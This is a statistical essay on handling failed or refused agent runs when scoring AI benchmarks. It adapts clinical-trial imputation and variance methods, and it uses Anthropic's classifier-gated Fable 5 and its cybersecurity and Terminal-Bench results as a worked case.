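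Anthropic reports that Fable 5's classifiers fire consistently on all of its cybersecurity tests. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 runs. ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version, is also in a blocked category. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scored as follows:

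| Benchmark | What the score measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Runs that produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs the model made crash, or worse | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| ProgramBench | Hidden tests passed | 84–93% | 79–88% |

Mythos 5 is ahead on every one, so copying Opus 4.8's results would give Fable 5 too low a score each time. But the gap ranges from about 5 to 80 points, so adding a fixed amount to the reference rate, such as ten points, wouldn't correct for it.

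The size of the gap depends on what counts as success. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned it into a full exploit, while Mythos 5 usually did. When a benchmark's pass mark falls between two models' abilities, their success rates can be far apart. On ordinary tasks, the gap also varies with difficulty. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is fairly easy for both models, and by 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0.

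The set-ups differ in some details. Both models used the same agent software for the Firefox test and had five attempts at each flaw on ExploitBench. For ProgramBench, Anthropic took Opus 4.8's results from that model's system card, which used a nearly finished version of it. Anthropic also left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs did not reliably pass their own tests. The ProgramBench scores are ranges because they cover between one and five attempts, and they count hidden tests passed, not whole programs rebuilt. The set-up could therefore explain part of a five-point gap on ProgramBench, but the gaps on Firefox and ExploitBench are far too large to be explained this way.

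In biology, where Fable 5 also has classifiers, Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is smaller. Mythos 5 scored 69.2% to Opus 4.8's 66.6% on the verified version of SpatialBench, and 66.7% to 59.6% on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. These scores include any tasks that Fable 5 would have been allowed to do, so the gap on the blocked tasks alone could be larger or smaller.

### Blocked runs on Terminal-Bench

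Terminal-Bench 2.1 is closer to the 500-task example because the classifiers blocked only some of the runs. Anthropic ran each system five times on all 89 tasks with the same harness. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's runs, the system switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do equally well when nothing is blocked, the whole difference between them comes from the 20.9%. On those runs, Mythos 5 must have been ahead of the fallback by

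$$\frac{88.0-84.3}{0.209} \approx 18 \text{ points}.$$

The assumption is reasonable, since the two versions score nearly the same on benchmarks with few cybersecurity or biology tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. But the 18-point gap is a rough estimate. Chance variation between runs gives it a standard error of up to 11 points, so the true gap could be close to zero or as large as 40.

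The estimate is still informative when compared with the other runs. Fable 5 with its fallback beat Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points overall. If Opus 4.8 alone would have done as well on the blocked runs as it did when it took over, the whole difference comes from the other 79.1% of runs, where Fable 5 was ahead by about 2 points. An evaluator who saw only those unblocked runs would conclude that the two models were nearly interchangeable, and would then use Opus 4.8 to fill in the runs where they differed most.

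An 18-point error on a fifth of the runs moves the score by 3.7 points. In the 500-task example, an error of that size in the reference rate would cut coverage to about 73% with Rubin's variance and 57% with the repeated-sampling variance.

A plausible reason for the larger gap is that Anthropic added these safeguards because the new model was so capable in high-risk areas. On tests of skills such as exploit development, Anthropic describes it as only modestly ahead of Claude Mythos Preview, which was open only to selected partners, but far ahead of Opus 4.8. The classifiers therefore block an area where the fallback is a poor substitute. The pattern continued in the next generation, with Anthropic reporting that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests. But a model that refuses out of general caution, without a classifier aimed at its strongest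 skills, might not show the same pattern. The evidence also comes from one developer, and few others publish results for the same model with and without its safeguards. Even for Fable 5, the published results are incomplete. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that ideally there would be scores for both versions on every benchmark, along with how often the safeguards fired.

For refusals of this kind, copying the reference model's results on the same tasks probably gives a score that is too low. If the evaluator uses the reference model's overall success rate instead, the score could be too low or too high. The reference model is weaker than the target model on the refused tasks, which makes the rate too low, but those tasks may also be harder than average, which would make it too high.

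## Which methods give more trustworthy intervals?

In the 500-task example, Rubin's standard error is 2.46 points when the true one is 2.02. A wrong guess about the failed runs matters more, because it can move the score by 5 points or more. The bootstrap, Robins and Wang's formula and a fully Bayesian calculation all correct the standard error, but they depend on the same guess. An evaluator who doubts the guess has to widen the interval or find out more about the failed runs.

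### Resampling before imputing

The bootstrap imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from the data already in hand. von Hippel (2012), in *Maximum likelihood multiple imputation*, combined it with a simpler kind of imputation that fills gaps from the best estimate of the success rate, without first drawing a plausible rate at random. Bartlett and Hughes recommend a fast version of this method. In the 500-task example, it has four steps:

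1. Draw 500 target runs from the original 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Failed runs stay in the draw as failed runs. Draw 500 reference runs in the same way.
2. Calculate the reference model's success rate in this new sample and use it to fill in the failed runs at random. Do this twice, to get two completed tables.
3. Record the score from each table.
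4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times and average all 2,000 scores.

Under Rubin's rules, imputing from a single best estimate of the reference rate would make the variance too small. Here the rate varies between resamples, so the variance includes the uncertainty about that rate.

The scores vary between resamples because the runs differ, but also because the imputed outcomes are random. The two tables from the same resample differ only in their imputed outcomes, so comparing them shows how much variation to subtract. With $R$ resamples and $M$ tables from each, let $D_b$ be the variance of the resamples' average scores and $D_w$ the average variance between tables from the same resample. The variance of the final score is

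$$\left(1+\frac{1}{R}\right)D_b - \frac{D_w}{M}.$$

In the example, $D_b$ should be about 0.000457 and $D_w$ about 0.0001. The variance is then about 0.000408, which gives the correct standard error of 2.02 points.

To estimate how much the score would vary in a repeated study, the evaluator has to resample the runs first and then impute again for each resample, so that the imputations change along with the runs. If the evaluator imputes first and then resamples each completed table, the 100 imputed outcomes are treated as if they had been observed. Resampling then only reproduces the result of the ordinary variance formula, and adding the variance between tables gives Rubin's 2.46 points again.

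Bartlett and Hughes compared the methods on 10,000 simulated trials of 500 patients, with half the outcomes missing and imputed by jump to reference:

| Method | Coverage | Median width of interval | Seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's rules | 99.8% | 0.251 | 0.05 |
| Impute, then bootstrap, then Rubin's rules | 99.8% | 0.251 | 13.6 |
| Bootstrap, then impute ten times | 96.1% | 0.157 | 36.8 |
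| Bootstrap, then impute twice | 95.3% | 0.151 | 7.6 |

Resampling first also helps when Rubin's intervals are too narrow. In another simulation, the imputer wrongly assumed that men's and women's measurements varied equally. Rubin's intervals had 91% coverage, and the fast bootstrap's had 94%.

The bootstrap takes a few seconds or minutes of computing, because nobody has to run an agent again. Choosing what to resample is harder. Bartlett and Hughes assume independent observations, but five runs of the same task aren't independent. METR's time horizons come from about 230 tasks in about 80 families, typically with eight attempts per task. To account for the dependence, its bootstrap draws families first, then tasks within them, then attempts. METR does this separately for each model, which suits separate intervals. When an evaluator uses one model's results to fill another's gaps on the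 same tasks, they should draw each task together with both models' runs, to keep the correlation between them.

The method that Wolbers and colleagues proposed for trials can use a jackknife, which involves no randomness. The evaluator enters 0.5 for each failed run, gets 58% directly, and calculates the standard error by leaving out one task at a time. Noci and colleagues prefer the jackknife to the bootstrap for trials, partly because a regulator who repeats the analysis will get the same answer. But it isn't always more accurate. Nansereko and colleagues found that the jackknife slightly overestimated the standard error in simulations with very few outcomes after patients stopped treatment.

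### Robins and Wang's formula

Robins and Wang's formula gets the variance without resampling. It adds up three parts, which are easy to see in the 500-task example.

The first part of the score's variance comes from differences in what the target runs contribute. A finished run contributes one or zero, and a failed run contributes the imputed success rate, which is held fixed here. The second part is the variance of that rate multiplied by the square of its effect on the score. A fifth of the runs failed, so a one-point change in the rate moves the score by 0.2 points. The third part is a covariance, which matters when the runs used to estimate the imputed rate also affect the score in another way.

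| Where the imputed rate comes from | Contributions | Uncertain rate | Covariance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target model's own finished runs | 0.000384 | 0.000024 | 0.000192 | 2.45 |
| The reference model, on different tasks | 0.000387 | 0.000020 | 0 | 2.02 |
| The reference model, on the same tasks | 0.000387 | 0.000020 | 0.000078 | 2.20 |

(The last row assumes the correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results that earlier calculations used.)

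The covariance column accounts for the excess in Rubin's variance, which leaves room for a covariance of about 0.0002 in all three cases.

In *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching*, Yu, D'Agostino McGowan and Williamson (October 2026) tested the formula on Robins and Wang's original example, an invented study of children at a daycare centre. The outcome was missing for 60% of the older children, and the imputer assumed that outcomes varied equally at all ages. Each test used 2,500 simulated studies. With 1,000 children per study, Rubin's 95% intervals contained the true value about 72% of the time when the older children's outcomes varied more, and 99.9% of the time when the younger children's did. Robins and Wang's intervals contained it 94.6% and 95.4% of the time in the same two cases.

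It did less well in small studies. With 150 children, its coverage fell to about 90% in some cases, so an evaluator with 50 or 100 tasks shouldn't rely on it heavily. In one test, the chance of observing an outcome also depended on the outcome itself, which biased the estimate to 0.94 when the truth was 1. With 1,000 children, both formulas' intervals then contained the truth only about 64% of the time, since, as Yu and colleagues point out, a better variance estimate does not remove bias.

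The formula is much faster than the bootstrap, but it requires derivatives of both the imputation model and the analysis. Yu and colleagues' free software package calculates them for linear and logistic regression. For a plain success rate, you can do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. The bootstrap is easier for more complicated results, such as METR's time horizon.

### A Bayesian calculation without imputed datasets

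Another option, described by Bartlett, is to apply the assumption to the whole analysis without creating completed datasets. The evaluator writes the score as a formula containing only quantities that the data can estimate, which here is the earlier formula for the pooled score, $(1-q)\,p_a + q\,p_r$. They then draw a value for each quantity from its posterior distribution, calculate the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores runs from about 54.0% to 62.0%, the same interval as with the correct repeated-sampling variance. The calculation is congenial by construction because there is no separate analyst using a different formula.

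The drawback, according to Bartlett, is that each set of assumptions needs a new formula, which can be complicated to derive for trials with several kinds of interruption. The formula for a benchmark score is usually simple. If crashed runs are assumed to succeed at the target model's own rate and refusals at the reference model's, the formula gains one term. The analysis still has to account for related tasks and repeated runs, or the interval will be too narrow.

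These corrections suit failed runs for which the reference assumption is already credible. It is credible, for example, when a product sends refused requests to the reference model but the evaluator tested the product without that fallback.

### Treating the assumption as uncertain

The evaluator can easily extend the Bayesian calculation by replacing a fixed assumption with a range of plausible ones. In their 2025 paper, Nansereko and colleagues do this for patients who stop taking a drug, using $k$ for the share of the drug's benefit that remains after stopping. If $k$ is 0, the benefit disappears at once, as in jump to reference. If $k$ is 1, patients keep all the benefit they had when they stopped. The researchers give $k$ a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about it before seeing relevant data. For example, a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard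 deviation of 0.5 means that they expect no benefit to remain but wouldn't be surprised if half of it did.

In their simulated diabetes trials, the average standard errors were:

| Share of drug group that stops | $k$ fixed at 0 | $k$ uncertain, standard deviation 0.5 | Rubin's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.131 |
| 50% | 0.092 | 0.154 | 0.150 |

As more patients stop, the standard error shrinks if $k$ is fixed but grows if $k$ is uncertain, as most people would expect with missing data. Coverage was close to 95% when each simulated trial had its own true $k$, drawn from the prior, which is an unusual kind of repetition. The intervals would be too wide if the true value were always exactly 0. They could miss the truth most of the time if it were always far from what the researchers expected, because the data can't correct a bad prior when nobody measures patients after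 they stop.

The nearest equivalent for agents is a weight between the reference model's success rate and the target model's own:

$$\theta = (1-q)\,p_a + q\,[\,p_r + k(p_a-p_r)\,].$$

In the 500-task example, the failed runs succeed 50% of the time if $k$ is 0 and 60% if $k$ is 1, so the score moves only from 58% to 60%. A prior on $k$ centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the standard error from 2.0 to about 2.3 points.

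This reasonably describes doubt about which model is the better guide, but it misses most of what can go wrong. If timed-out runs would have succeeded 11.8% of the time, as Buchanan and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench, $k$ would have to be about −3.8. If both models have the same success rate, changing $k$ does nothing, even if every failed run was on an impossible task. Similarly, in Nansereko and colleagues' simulations, making $k$ uncertain hardly changed the standard error when the drug had no effect, because there was no benefit to keep or lose.

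### Shifting the imputed rate

A shift parameter covers a wider range of possibilities. Instead of mixing the two models' rates, the evaluator adds an amount $\delta$ to the reference rate for the failed runs. In the 500-task example, the score is $58\% + 0.2\delta$. If $\delta$ is uncertain, with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the variance becomes

$$V + q^2\tau^2.$$

Suppose the evaluator expects that the failed runs would have succeeded as often as the reference model's, but this estimate could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The standard error then rises to 3.6 points, and the interval is 50.9% to 65.1%. With ten times as many tasks and reference runs, the standard error would fall only to 3.1 points, because running more tasks doesn't show what would have happened in the failed runs.

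The extra width from Rubin's rules is equivalent to a $\tau$ of 7 points here, but it shrinks as the data grow, as in the trials. An evaluator who wants the interval to allow for doubt can instead choose the amount directly.

The shift values are hard to justify. Different causes of failure call for different shifts, usually negative for memory crashes and perhaps positive for some refusals. Noci and colleagues' software for trials lets the user vary the shift by group, timing of the interruption and other factors, but it accepts only fixed values.

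In a tipping-point analysis, the evaluator varies $\delta$ until the conclusion changes, then judges whether that value is plausible, instead of choosing one value in advance. In the 500-task example with different tasks for each model, the target model leads the reference model by 8 points after imputation. The lead stops being statistically significant if the failed runs would have succeeded less than about 36% of the time, and it disappears if they would have succeeded only 10% of the time. If a provider's rate limit caused the failures, 36% is implausibly low for a model that usually succeeds 60% of the time, so the conclusion holds. If the failures were timeouts, a success rate below 36% is quite possible, and the result doesn't justify confidence that the target model is better.

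With Rubin's variance, the lead loses significance at about 43% instead of 36%. The choice of variance therefore affects the conclusion only if the true rate is between these two values, which is a narrow range given how little evaluators usually know about failed runs.

Evaluators can also look for a tipping point, the amount of doubt at which the conclusion changes. For duloxetine, Nansereko and colleagues widened the prior for $k$ until the interval for the drug's effect reached zero, which took far more doubt than they considered plausible.

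Worst-case bounds require no judgement about the failed runs, but the earlier range of 48% to 68% doesn't account for chance variation. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives about 44% to 72%, and this interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the failed runs would have done.

An interval of 28 points is too wide for most purposes, but the evaluator can narrow it by making the mild assumption that the failed runs would have gone no better than the finished ones. The bounds are then 48% and 60%, or about 44% to 65% with chance variation included. The assumption is reasonable for most timeouts and memory crashes but risky for refusals, because a model may refuse tasks that it would find easy.

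Tipping points and bounds require almost no computation. They are most useful for refusals, where an evaluator often has no way to get the missing results. Bounds are also the simplest choice when few runs fail.

### Rerunning a sample of the failed runs

Unlike trial statisticians, evaluators can often go back and obtain the missing outcomes. Rerunning all 100 failed runs may be too expensive, especially with a longer time limit, but evaluators can rerun a random sample and use the results in place of the assumption.

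Suppose the evaluator picks 20 of the 100 failed runs at random and reruns them with whatever they lacked, and 5 succeed. The estimated success rate for the failed runs is 25%, so the score is $0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 53\%$. The variance formula for imputation from a reference model still applies, with the 20 reruns in place of the 500 reference runs and 25% in place of 50%. The original runs contribute 0.000423 to the variance and the reruns contribute 0.000375, so the standard error is 2.8 points. The table shows the effect of rerunning more or fewer, if a quarter of them succeed each time:

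| Failed runs rerun | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 46.3–59.7% |
| 20 | 2.8 | 47.5–58.5% |
| 40 | 2.5 | 48.2–57.8% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 48.6–57.4% |

Twenty reruns add 4% to the number of runs in the evaluation. The resulting interval is wider than the one from imputation with the correct variance, but it is centred on the right score, whereas imputation would still give 58%. After 40 reruns, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the original runs, so there is little reason to rerun the rest.

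A small sample of reruns also works well when combined with a prior. Suppose the evaluator's prior for the failed runs is centered on the reference model's 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Combining this with 5 successes in 20 reruns gives an estimate of about 32% for the failed runs, and a score of 54.5% with a standard error of 2.6 points. The reruns get more weight than the prior, and a larger sample would get even more.

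The March 2026 paper by Nansereko and colleagues tests the medical equivalent. They simulated trials with 500 patients per group, in which half the drug group stopped treatment. Only a tenth of the patients who stopped had later measurements, or about 25 in the drug group. When the drug's benefit disappeared after stopping, the results were:

| Method | True standard error | Estimated standard error | Coverage |
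|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes observed | 0.078 | 0.079 | 95.4% |
| Standard imputation that adjusts for time since stopping | 0.184 | 0.164 | 92.2% |
| Imputation with $k$ estimated, very weak prior | 0.102 | 0.104 | 94.8% |
| Imputation with $k$ estimated, prior standard deviation 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 94.8% |
| Jump to reference with Rubin's rules | 0.065 | 0.093 | 99.3% |

The two middle methods use the reference group to describe how patients fare after stopping, then adjust that description using data from the 25 patients. They get their standard errors from a bootstrap, because Rubin's rules would make them too large. Their coverage is close to 95% even when the true $k$ is the same in every trial, which the earlier method without follow-up data could not achieve. The prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 had an unfair advantage because the researchers centred it on the true value.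 The very weak prior had no such advantage, but results with it were still much better than the standard method's.

Those simulations assume that the patients with later measurements are a random selection of everyone who stopped. In a real trial, healthier or more conscientious patients may be more likely to attend. An evaluator can make the assumption true by using a random number generator to choose which failed runs to repeat, as long as nobody replaces an awkward run with an easier one. If a rerun fails again, its result is still missing, and leaving it out brings back the original problem.

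Reruns suit crashes best. They also work for timeouts if the score is meant to measure what the agent could do with more time. But Anthropic's experiments showed that extra memory can make a task easier for every run, so the rerun should remove the cause of the failure and change as little else as possible. Rerunning refusals usually requires a version of the model without the safeguards, which most evaluators can't get.

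### Using the reference model as a predictor

An evaluator who can't rerun anything can still make better use of the reference model by treating its result on each task as a clue to how hard that task is, if both models attempted the same tasks. This doesn't require assuming that the two models are equally good.

Suppose the reference model solved 200 of the 400 tasks that the target model finished. The target model solved 80% of those 200 tasks and 40% of the other 200, which gives the familiar 240 successes. On the 100 tasks where the target model's run failed, the reference model solved only 30, so these tasks seem to be harder. If the same pattern holds, the target model would have solved 80% of the 30 and 40% of the remaining 70:

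$$0.8 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 70 = 52.$$

The score is 292 out of 500, or 58.4%. Other ways of filling the same gaps give different answers:

| How the evaluator fills the 100 gaps | Imputed successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's overall success rate | 60 | 60.0% |
| Reference result as a predictor | 52 | 58.4% |
| Reference model's overall success rate (46%) | 46 | 57.2% |
| Reference result copied task by task | 30 | 54.0% |

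Imputing from the target model's overall rate ignores the evidence that the failed tasks are harder. Copying the reference model's results uses that evidence but also gives the target model the reference model's weaknesses. The predictor adjusts for difficulty and still reflects the target model's own ability, as far as the finished runs show it.

It also makes Rubin's rules work again. The imputed outcomes now come from the target model's own finished runs, divided into two groups, and the analyst's average over all 500 tasks fits the same Bayesian model. Rubin's variance is

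$$T = W + B = 0.000486 + 0.000113 = 0.000599,$$

which equals the repeated-sampling variance. The standard error is 2.4 points and the interval is 53.6% to 63.2%. That is about as wide as the interval from dropping the failed runs, but its centre is 1.6 points lower.

The method needs results from both models on the same tasks, which many benchmarks already have, and enough finished runs in each group to estimate the two rates. It can correct for only part of the difference in difficulty, because in a single run the reference model may fail an easy task or solve a hard one by chance. Several runs of the reference model, or results from several reference models, would measure difficulty better.

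The remaining assumption is that among tasks with the same reference result, failed runs would have had similar results to finished ones. This is plausible for provider outages that mostly interrupt long, hard tasks. It is doubtful for timeouts, since a run may be slow because the agent is stuck on a task that other agents solve easily. It could also be badly wrong for refusals like those of Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench. The model's estimated lead over its fallback was much larger on blocked runs than on unblocked ones, so a predictor that learned from the unblocked runs would underestimate the model.

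### A benchmark with several kinds of failure

Each cause of failure has its own best remedy, so an evaluator can apply several remedies to the same benchmark. Suppose 40 of the 100 failed runs hit a rate limit, 40 timed out and 20 were refusals, and the score is meant to measure what the target model could do without interruptions.

The evaluator reruns all 40 rate-limited runs, and 24 succeed. They then rerun a random 20 of the 40 timeouts with a longer limit, and 5 succeed, so they estimate 10 successes among all 40. They have no evidence about the refusals, so they use bounds of 0 and 20 successes. The total is between 274 and 294 out of 500, or 54.8% to 58.8%. Chance variation, including the uncertainty from rerunning only half of the timeouts, widens the interval to about 50% to 63%. This method requires 60 extra runs, but its interval is less than half as wide as the 44% to 72% from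 bounds alone and doesn't depend on the reference model.
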